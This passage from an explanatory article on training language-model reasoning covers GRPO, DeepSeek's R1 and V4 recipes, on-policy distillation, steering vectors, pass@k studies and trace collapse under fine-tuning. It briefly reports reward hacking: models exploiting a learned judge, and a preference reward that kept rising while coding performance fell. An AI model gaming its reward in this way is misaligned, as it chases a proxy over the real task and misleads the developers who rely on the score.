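where $G$ is the number of responses. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each right response gets $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. Training then makes the two right responses more probable and the six wrong ones less probable.

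The size of the advantage depends on how hard the question is for the model. If only one response in eight is right, that response gets an advantage of +2.65. If seven are right, each gets only +0.38, and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the comparison gives no signal. GRPO therefore needs questions that the model can sometimes solve, much as STaR does.

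Every token in a response shares the same advantage, so the reward doesn't distinguish sound steps from flawed ones within it. Training discourages a sound step in a failed solution and encourages a flawed step if the answer happens to be right. Over many samples, though, sound steps should appear more often in successful solutions.

The full objective adds two safeguards:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \Big( \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon) A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) \Big)\right]$$

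Here $\rho_i$ is the current probability of response $i$ divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The two probabilities differ because DeepSeek sampled 8,192 responses at a time and trained on them in 16 batches, so the model had changed by the later batches. Clipping limits how much the objective can increase as the model moves away from the version that wrote the responses. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises the model for differing from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest model every 400 steps.

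Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the final reward from a partial response. This prediction is difficult when a long chain of thought may later reverse its earlier steps. In DeepSeek's comparison of the two algorithms on the MATH problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but came close after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage there was that it needed less computation and tuning.

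### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying RL to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters (37 billion active per token), without any SFT beforehand. But the prompt template included an instruction to reason before answering, so RL began with a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt and strengthened the model's response to it.

DeepSeek's reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. A program compared mathematical answers with a reference and ran code against test cases. Neither part measured the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided using a trained model as the judge because models in training learn to exploit such a judge's flaws. It also left mathematical proofs out of the data because they are hard to check.

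Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training but became far more frequent after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as an "aha moment" in which the model learned to rethink its approach. But DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and both response length and accuracy jumped at that point, so the higher limit may explain part of the change.

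R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek dealt with this in the four stages of R1's training:

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on the base model | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| R1, stage 1 | SFT of the base model on thousands of edited traces | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| R1, stage 2 | RL, with an added reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 72.0% |
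| R1, stage 3 | SFT of the base model, starting again, on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| R1, final | RL on checkable problems and general requests | 79.8% | 83.3% |

For stage 1, DeepSeek collected correct and readable traces from R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote others in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek did this mainly to make the product more appealing. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek acknowledges that this vivid style mostly reflects its own engineering and may lead users to trust the model too much. The AIME score dropped at this stage, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples.

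Stage 3 resembles one round of STaR on a much larger scale. DeepSeek sampled several responses per question from the stage 2 model and kept the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning traces. It added about 200,000 examples of tasks such as writing and translation, then trained the original base model on the combined set. The new model scored slightly higher on AIME than the stage 2 model. Training on text alone was therefore enough to reproduce most of what the earlier RL had achieved, at least as measured by AIME.

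DeepSeek turned prompted reasoning directly into training data for R1. To create some of the added examples, it prompted its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, to write a chain of thought before answering certain general requests. The examples for simple messages such as "hello" contained no steps, so the training data covered when to reason as well as how.

The final stage also rewarded responses that a trained model predicted people would prefer. DeepSeek used this reward only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led the model to exploit it. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

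DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller open-weight models, without any RL:

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% | 94.5% |

GPT-4o scored 9.3% on the same AIME problems. When DeepSeek instead applied RL to Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps, the model reached 47.0%, far below the distilled version. The comparison somewhat favours distillation, because the traces came from a much larger model that had already undergone compute-intensive RL. RL alone also worked less reliably on small models. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters didn't meaningfully improve AIME scores, although a later run on the mathematics model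 Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary instruction-tuned version.

### On-policy distillation

A student trained off-policy on a teacher's traces will, when working alone, make mistakes that the teacher would not have made, and it has not been trained to continue from them. *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that these errors can accumulate from step to step. RL avoids this because the model trains on its own attempts, but RL provides only one reward for a response that may be thousands of tokens long.

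On-policy distillation combines the student's own text with detailed feedback from a teacher.

| Method | Who writes the training text | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's traces | Teacher | The teacher's choice of token at every position |
| RL on checkable answers | Student | One reward for the whole response |
| On-policy distillation | Student | The teacher's probabilities at every position |

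In a common version, which *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) describes as RL with a reward for each token, the reward for the student's token $y_t$ is

$$r_t = \log \pi_{T}(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's probability. Suppose the student, working on the oranges problem, writes that six apples cost 20 dollars. It gave "20" a probability of 0.4, while the teacher, reading the same text, gives it 0.01. The reward is $\log(0.01/0.4) \approx -3.7$, so training makes "20" less likely at that point. If the student had instead written "18", with a probability of 0.5 from the student and 0.98 from the teacher, the reward would have been about +0.7. The feedback falls on the wrong number itself, whereas GRPO would have penalised the whole response.

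A developer can also compare the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible next token, at greater computing cost. The loss at each position is then

$$D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

with the sum running over the vocabulary. After the mistake about the apples, the teacher might favour a token such as "Wait", which begins a correction. The student can then learn to recover from an error of its own, which a correct teacher trace would never have contained.

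The method needs no answer key, so it can cover tasks that a program can't mark. But its loss is lowest when the student exactly matches the teacher, so it gives no direct incentive to find solutions to which the teacher assigns low probability. RL, in contrast, rewards any response that passes the check.

The same approach improves context distillation. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, let the student answer without a prompt and had a prompted teacher score each token. They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with prompts designed for medical questions and for recognising harmful content:

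| Version of the model | Medical | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without the prompt | 59.4% | 30.7% |
| Original, with the prompt | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| After off-policy context distillation | 71.0% | 83.3% |
| After on-policy context distillation | 76.3% | 83.1% |

Both trained versions beat the prompted original, so a student trained to match a teacher's probabilities can be more accurate than the teacher. Training on the student's own text helped with the medical questions but not with the safety ones. Ye and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on mathematics, with a prompt made of lessons the model had drawn from its earlier solutions. Accuracy was 75.0% without the prompt, 77.6% with it and 79.7% after on-policy training. Because Qwen3-8B was already reasoning natively, this result doesn't show whether training can create step-by-step reasoning, only that a model can absorb useful advice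 through training.

On-policy distillation normally requires the teacher's token probabilities, which are unavailable when a developer can obtain only the teacher's text. *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (2026) instead uses a frozen copy of the student. The copy takes the teacher's trace as context and assigns probabilities to the tokens in the student's own attempt, so these probabilities reflect the teacher's solution.

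### Published practice in 2026

DeepSeek has moved on from the R1 recipe. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company now trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, each with SFT followed by GRPO. It then uses on-policy distillation to combine more than ten of these specialists in a single student. This replaces the stage in which the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, learned from a mixture of RL tasks. The new loss is a weighted sum over the specialists $E_i$:

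$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

The student is meant to learn mainly from the specialist that suits the current task. DeepSeek says this avoids the loss of performance that often comes from mixing RL tasks or averaging models' weights. DeepSeek compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary because scoring only the sampled token gave noisy updates and often made training unstable. The technique has been used on large students too, including the larger V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

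It is harder to tell how widely other developers use on-policy distillation. *Finding the Evidence* (2026) calls it the dominant way to teach small models to reason, and *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* reports that frontier models have adopted it. Both papers propose improvements to the method, so they may overstate its importance. Still, *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites guides to using it in two training tools, verl and Tinker, so it has spread beyond individual experiments.

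The older methods also remain in use. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists three common recipes for open-weight models: SFT followed by RL, SFT on a teacher's traces, and merging the weights of compatible models.

V4 has learned to reason without being asked, but it still relies partly on a prompt for its longest reasoning. DeepSeek trained it to work at three levels of effort, using different length penalties during RL, and the lowest level skips the reasoning. For the highest level, DeepSeek places an instruction before the conversation to break the problem down thoroughly and write out every intermediate step.

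## Does training create reasoning, or make an existing ability the default?

R1-Zero's large gain during RL has two possible explanations. RL may have taught the base model ways of reasoning that it lacked. Alternatively, the base model may have already learned from its original training text how to write sound steps, check a result and change its approach, and RL taught it when to use these skills.

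The evidence mostly suggests that RL makes an existing ability the default when the base model has already seen plenty of worked mathematics. Distillation seems to add more, since the student learns from steps it would rarely have written itself. Part of the dispute is about what counts as having an ability. A base model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts has the ability in one sense, but a user who asks only once will probably get a wrong answer.

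### Changing how the answer begins

Wang and Zhou, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting*, turned the apples example from Mistral-7B into a general method. They start one answer from each of the model's ten most probable first tokens and complete each by greedy decoding. They keep the answer in which the model is most confident, measured by the probability gap between its top two choices for the answer's tokens. The input contains only the question in a plain question-and-answer format.

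CoT-decoding raised the GSM8K accuracy of the base model PaLM-2 Large from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% of its instruction-tuned version. Mistral-7B rose from 9.9% to 25.1%. Taking the most common of ten ordinarily sampled answers gave only 40.6% for PaLM-2 Large and 12.9% for Mistral-7B, because most samples still began with a direct answer. Some of the gain from CoT-decoding comes from choosing well among ten answers, so these results don't show that the base model reasons this well in a single attempt.

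It also found mostly short chains, and correct ones became hard to find once a task needed three or more steps. On the coin problem, PaLM-2 Large improved from 70% to 94% with two possible flips but only from 48% to 55% with four.

Newer base models can produce much longer chains. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) looked for a single opening that would work on every problem. They took the 20 two-token openings that a base model was most likely to write, sampled answers to 30 problems with each, and kept the opening whose answers agreed with one another most. For Olmo-3-7B, it was a full stop and a blank line, then "Okay". Starting its answers this way raised the base model's MATH500 score from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with RL. For Qwen3-14B, the opening was "Alright," and the score rose from 72%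 to 87%, about the same as the RL-trained version.

RL had made the same openings more common, raising the probability of Olmo's from 0.14 to 0.65 and of Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58. After the first two tokens, the base and RL models assigned similar probabilities to the next token, given the same text. Extra length doesn't explain the gain, since some other openings led to responses about twice as long that scored below the unaided base model. This is strong evidence that RL can work mainly by making an existing behaviour the default. But these RL runs lasted 300 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, so they provide little evidence about what much longer training adds.

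The existing behaviour may itself come from reasoning traces in the pretraining data. Olmo's developers included synthetic traces in its mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data, and 83% of those traces begin with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the mid-training data and repeated a shortened version of that stage. Starting the response with "Chicken" then produced a MATH500 score of 37.2%, compared with 2.4% without the edit. The base model had therefore learned from the traces to associate a word with reasoning, much as a distilled student might. None of the openings they tested worked for Llama-3.1-8B, so the result may depend on what a developer puts into pretraining.

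An ability missing from pretraining can be hard to add later. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with a model pretrained only on error-free mathematical solutions. Fine-tuning did not teach the model to correct errors unless the fine-tuning lasted about as long as pretraining.

### Steering a base model from the inside

As a transformer processes a token, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A steering vector is another list of the same length that researchers add to the activations:

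$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original list, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. For example, the right vector can make a model more likely to check its work, with no change to the prompt or weights.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used such vectors to build a hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model trained from it:

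1. Collect the reasoning model's chains of thought and average its activations over each sentence. Use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each sentence by a few features, to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step.
2. For each kind, train a steering vector that makes the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model would have written at points where the two disagree.
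3. Let the base model write an answer while the reasoning model reads the same text. If both prefer the same next token, keep it. If not, use the reasoning model's activations to choose a kind of step, and add the matching vector to the base model.

The share of the gap recovered is the hybrid's gain over the base model divided by the reasoning model's gain. These are some of the results on MATH500:

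| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | Base score | Hybrid score | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | RL | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | RL | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
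| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

The hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap across four RL-trained models and three sets of mathematics problems. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, but this matches their results only if QwQ-32B counts as distilled. The four purely distilled models average about 8%. The three 32-billion-parameter rows are the fairest comparison, because they share a base model and their reasoning models score about the same.

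Steering affected only about 5 to 12% of the tokens in the RL-trained pairs, so the vectors can't have determined the solutions word by word. The choice of vector also mattered. In tests with two of these pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, while choosing the kind of step at random recovered only 20 to 28%.

Even when recovery is high, training may have taught the model something important. The reasoning model uses all the hybrid's text so far to select when to intervene and with which kind of step, an ability it acquired in training. When the researchers steered at random positions instead, recovery fell to −8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter pair and 28% for the 32-billion one. Knowing when to check a result may be a large part of what people mean by reasoning well. A low recovery is also ambiguous. Distillation may have changed the steps themselves or, as the researchers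 acknowledge, they may have failed to find vectors that would reproduce them.

A smaller study, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025), looked at one behaviour, backtracking, in which a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another. The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek's distilled version, which was fine-tuned on R1's traces and often backtracks. They ran the distilled model's traces through the base model, averaged the activations from shortly before each backtrack, and subtracted the average over all the text. This gave them a steering vector made entirely from the base model's activations.

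Adding this vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The vector was similar to one made from the distilled model's activations, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction. Yet neither vector made the base model backtrack at any strength tested. The base model already represented something relevant to backtracking, but only the distilled model used it to backtrack.

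So a model may have a representation before training without showing the behaviour. This is consistent with the hybrid recovering only about 1% of the gap on MATH500 for the same pair of models. Ward and colleagues call the finding an existence proof, because the direction is often active when there is no backtracking, and the distilled model sometimes backtracks when the direction is inactive.

Researchers can also train the vectors with RL while keeping the model's weights frozen. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, report that adding one trained vector per layer can match full RL fine-tuning. They then trained vectors one at a time to see what each did. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap to full training, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. It worked mainly by making the response more likely to start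 with "To". Putting "To" at the start of the response raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

A vector contains a few thousand numbers, compared with the model's billions of weights, so it can hold little new mathematical knowledge. The vector results are therefore better evidence for an existing ability than the hybrid results, because the hybrid needs a trained reasoning model at every step. But the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A small change can also have large effects on a long response, so the size of the vector doesn't measure how much the behaviour changed.

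### Counting the problems a model can solve

Pass@k approaches the question from outside the model. If RL only makes existing solutions more likely, a base model given enough attempts should solve everything the trained model can. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

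Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first with probability 0.02 and the second with probability 0.5. After RL, the probabilities are 0 and 0.9. The average scores are:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 45% |
| 8 | 57% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

RL has made the model much better for a user who wants one answer, but it has also removed a solution that the base model found about once in 50 attempts. The base model overtakes the RL-trained model once each gets four attempts.

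Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RL, using the same prompt for both. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models passed them on every mathematics benchmark when given more attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The trend was the same in programming and in problems with images, though most of the starting models there had already had some instruction training.

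With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. Luck is a hard way to explain the programming results, since code has to pass a set of tests. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models could solve. The base model had written at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the base model had written a valid chain for 5 of 6, excluding one unclear case.

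They also measured how well the base model predicted the RL-trained model's responses, and found that it predicted them about as well as its own more typical responses. This is weaker evidence because it covers only two AIME problems and the measure averages over tokens. Such an average can show that the writing was ordinary for the base model, but not how often that model would reach the right answer.

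RL did not create the solutions in a small test on GSM8K either. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered incorrectly with greedy decoding but correctly after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and 23.5% of its attempts were correct. Much of the gain from RL came from better formatting, although longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

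Distillation had a different effect. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored well above its base model at every number of attempts Yue and colleagues tested, and they attribute this to new patterns it learned from R1. The result agrees with the hybrid study, which used a very different method.

A pass@k score of zero means only that no success appeared in the sample. A model that solves a problem on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. A pass@256 score of zero therefore can't show whether RL has removed an ability or made it very rare.

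### Evidence that RL can widen coverage

A fall in the average can hide problems that a model has newly learned to solve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that if a model solves a problem one time in eight, its Pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 1. More training on the problem can't raise that score, but it can make the model's responses less varied, so that it loses rare solutions to other problems.

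In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for 20 passes over the MATH training problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average Pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar balance for GRPO, with 5.4% of problems gained and 6.3% lost.

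Such counts vary partly by chance, so an experiment that changed the training is more convincing. Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed. The model learns nothing from these problems under ordinary GRPO, so they penalised every wrong answer, which lowers the probability of the failed responses and raises that of alternatives. The trained model's pass@256 was higher than the base model's on the difficult benchmarks.

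The method built on this idea mostly prevented losses. On three of four benchmarks, its Pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's. On AIME 2025, it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of only three problems.

More RL can therefore narrow coverage when a model keeps training on problems it can already solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites other studies which found that longer, carefully controlled RL widens coverage. How often the base model already succeeds seems to matter as much as the length of training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that RL usually raised Pass@1 (success with one attempt) and lowered Pass@1024 (success within 1,024 attempts), especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised a Qwen3 model's Pass@1 from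 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%.

Earlier training can also leave less for RL to improve. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both Pass@1 and Pass@32. When SFT came first, SFT greatly raised Pass@32 and the RL that followed lowered it slightly.

RL may add more in tasks where a model acts over many turns. *KARL* (2026) trained GLM 4.5 Air to search for information, and the trained model's best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in sixteen. That is a large improvement, but the base model might still catch up with more attempts. Yue and colleagues often saw this happen only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

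Cai and colleagues widened coverage more clearly by combining RL with a small number of solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions, and then applied GRPO. Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised average Pass@256 by 9.8 points, while RL alone lowered it by 0.5. The result supports using RL to practise new steps, but the steps themselves may have come from the teacher.

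The two explanations also overlap, because a model that becomes more reliable at steps it can already do can solve problems that were practically out of reach. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL works this way. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the solution is $0.6^{20}$, or about 1 in 27,000, so its Pass@256 is only 0.9%. If RL on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 0.9, that chance becomes $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ and Pass@256 is almost 100%.

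## Does the behaviour last, and can the steps become unwritten?

Companies often fine-tune an open-weight reasoning model on their own questions and answers, which rarely include reasoning traces. This can accidentally train the model out of reasoning by default within a few hundred training updates. Deliberately removing the written steps while keeping the accuracy they bring is much harder. Researchers have done it for multiplication and some other narrow tasks, but on school word problems, models that skip the steps still do considerably worse than models that write them.

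### How fine-tuning switches reasoning off

The problem is older than reasoning models. In 2022, Google researchers working on the Flan models found that fine-tuning PaLM only on data without written steps made it worse at step-by-step reasoning on new tasks. Adding nine datasets with written steps made it better.

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, measured the loss in four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their main training set had 2,674 chemistry questions, each with an explanation and an answer but no reasoning trace. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, writes its reasoning in a marked field before the answer, and its default format leaves this field empty when an example has no trace. Let $e$ be the empty field and $a$ the answer. Apart from a term for the question itself, the SFT loss on a question $q$ is

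$$-\log \pi_\theta(e \mid q) - \log \pi_\theta(a \mid q, e)$$

The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to leave the field empty, so training directly rewards it for skipping the reasoning.

Twist and colleagues counted a trace as valid if it was complete, not empty and separate from the answer, whatever its quality. On chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B's rate of valid traces fell from 73% to about 10% after 400 training steps and to zero by step 700. With four examples per step, the model had seen only about 1,600 examples by step 400, which is less than one pass through the data. These are the results before training and after 2,000 steps, on 256 questions per test:

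| Test | Valid traces before | Valid traces after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 73.0% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 54.1% |
| GSM8K | 98.4% | 60.2% | 95.3% | 79.5% |
| EvalPlus (Python programming) | 93.8% | 92.0% | 65.6% | 67.4% |

A developer who checked only the chemistry answers would have seen a clear improvement and missed the loss.

On GSM8K, the fine-tuned model still got 98.4% of answers right when it wrote a valid trace. Twist and colleagues infer that it had become less likely to reason, not worse at reasoning. Most of the lost accuracy seems to come from traces that the model started but didn't finish, which have no separate answer after them. This happened on 18.2% of the questions, and the model left the reasoning field empty on another 21.7%. If all the unfinished responses counted as wrong, the model must have answered about 93% of questions correctly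 when it left the field empty. It may have skipped the trace mainly on easy questions, or it may have written its steps in the visible answer, like the explanations in its training data.

The loss was often worst in the subject the model was trained on. When Twist and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics instead, valid traces quickly disappeared on GSM8K but mostly survived on programming. When they trained it on code, programming showed the clearest loss. They ran each experiment only once and did not test what causes the pattern. Plausibly, the model learns to skip the trace when a question resembles the training questions, because every training example pairs that kind of question with an empty field. This can't be the whole explanation, because training on mathematics also made the traces collapse in chemistry.

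How the training data represents missing reasoning also matters, and a model's default format can be the worse choice. When the examples omitted the reasoning field, Qwen3-8B kept valid traces on 96.3% of GSM8K questions but still lost all of them in chemistry. Llama-R1-8B, DeepSeek's distilled Llama model, instead did better with an empty field. Before training, it wrote valid traces for 57.4% of the chemistry questions. That share rose to 70.9% after training on examples with an empty field, but fell to 0.2% with the model's default format, which omits the field.

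### Keeping the traces

The simplest remedy is to leave the first term out of the loss. The model still learns to give the right answer after an empty field, but training no longer rewards it for producing one. Twist and colleagues compared this with adding traces from a teacher, GPT-5-mini. They showed the teacher each question with its answer and asked for a summary of the reasoning, much like the retries in STaR. The table gives the share of chemistry questions with valid traces after training:

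| Model | Default format | Empty field left out of the loss | Teacher's traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 81.4% | 99.2% |
| Nemotron-7B | 0.0% | 75.4% | 97.9% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 0.2% | 61.7% | 98.2% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 59.2% | 61.9% | 23.6% |

Both remedies worked for three of the models. With the reasoning field left out of the loss, however, Qwen3-8B reached only 42.8% accuracy in chemistry, compared with 50.8% with the teacher's traces and 54.1% under ordinary fine-tuning. Olmo-3-7B did worst with the teacher's traces, usually because it ended its response before closing the reasoning field, which Twist and colleagues can't explain.

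The traces that remained after ordinary fine-tuning seem to have been about as good as before. GPT-5-mini judged 94 of 100 GSM8K traces from the original Qwen3-8B to be correct, and 92 of 100 from the fine-tuned version. This was a small check on one model, but Lobo and colleagues had earlier found that fine-tuning can also damage the reasoning. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, lost its chemistry traces in the same way. All these experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, so updating all of a model's weights might give different results.

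### Removing the steps gradually

Long chains of thought are slow and expensive, so some researchers try to train models to do the same work without writing it down. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first train a model to write its steps, then delete them a few tokens at a time from the beginning and keep training. If a chain has $m$ tokens $z_1, \dots, z_m$ and training has removed the first $s$, the loss is

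$$-\log P_\theta(z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m, y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the question and $y$ the answer. For 12 × 34, the steps are 48 + 360 and the answer is 408. The training data writes each number with its last digit first:

| Tokens removed | Steps still written | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

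At each stage the model has to do slightly more of the reasoning internally. Deleting from the end worked much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because the last steps depend on all the earlier ones and leave the model few positions in which to compute them.

With this method, GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters and 12 layers, learned to multiply two 9-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any steps. It was 11 times faster than a version that wrote its steps. The same model scored zero when trained only on questions and answers. With 11-digit numbers, the model trained with this method still needed some written steps, but removing the others kept accuracy above 70% at four times the speed.

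On GSM8K, the method recovered only part of the benefit of written steps:

| Model | Trained on answers only | Steps removed gradually | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

Phi-3 gained almost nothing, and Deng and colleagues do not explain why.

Training was also slow and unstable. Removing eight tokens per pass over the data worked, but removing sixteen failed. Two runs on 9-digit multiplication differed only in random seed, and one never recovered its accuracy. The GSM8K chains in this experiment were only about 20 tokens long. At eight tokens per pass, removing one of DeepSeek's 6,100-token training traces would take more than 750 passes, so the method in this form is impractical for the long reasoning of current models.

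### What replaces the written steps

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of a two-layer transformer trained this way to multiply 4-digit numbers. The model got every test problem right. When trained only on questions and answers, the same architecture got less than 1% right, and a 12-layer version did no better.

To get digit $k$ of a product, counting from the right and starting at 0, one can add up the products of digits that belong in that column, along with the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the column before:

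$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}$$

The digit is the remainder when $\hat{c}_k$ is divided by 10, and the whole-number quotient carries to the next column. For 12 × 34, the first column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The second gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and 1 carries. The third gives 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which is 4, so the product is 408.

In the successful model, the first layer combined pairs of digits and stored their products at different positions in the text. The second layer collected the products needed for each digit of the answer. Bai and colleagues could read $\hat{c}_k$ from this model's activations much more accurately than from those of the failed one. The failed model learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never the four in the middle, which depend on many products.

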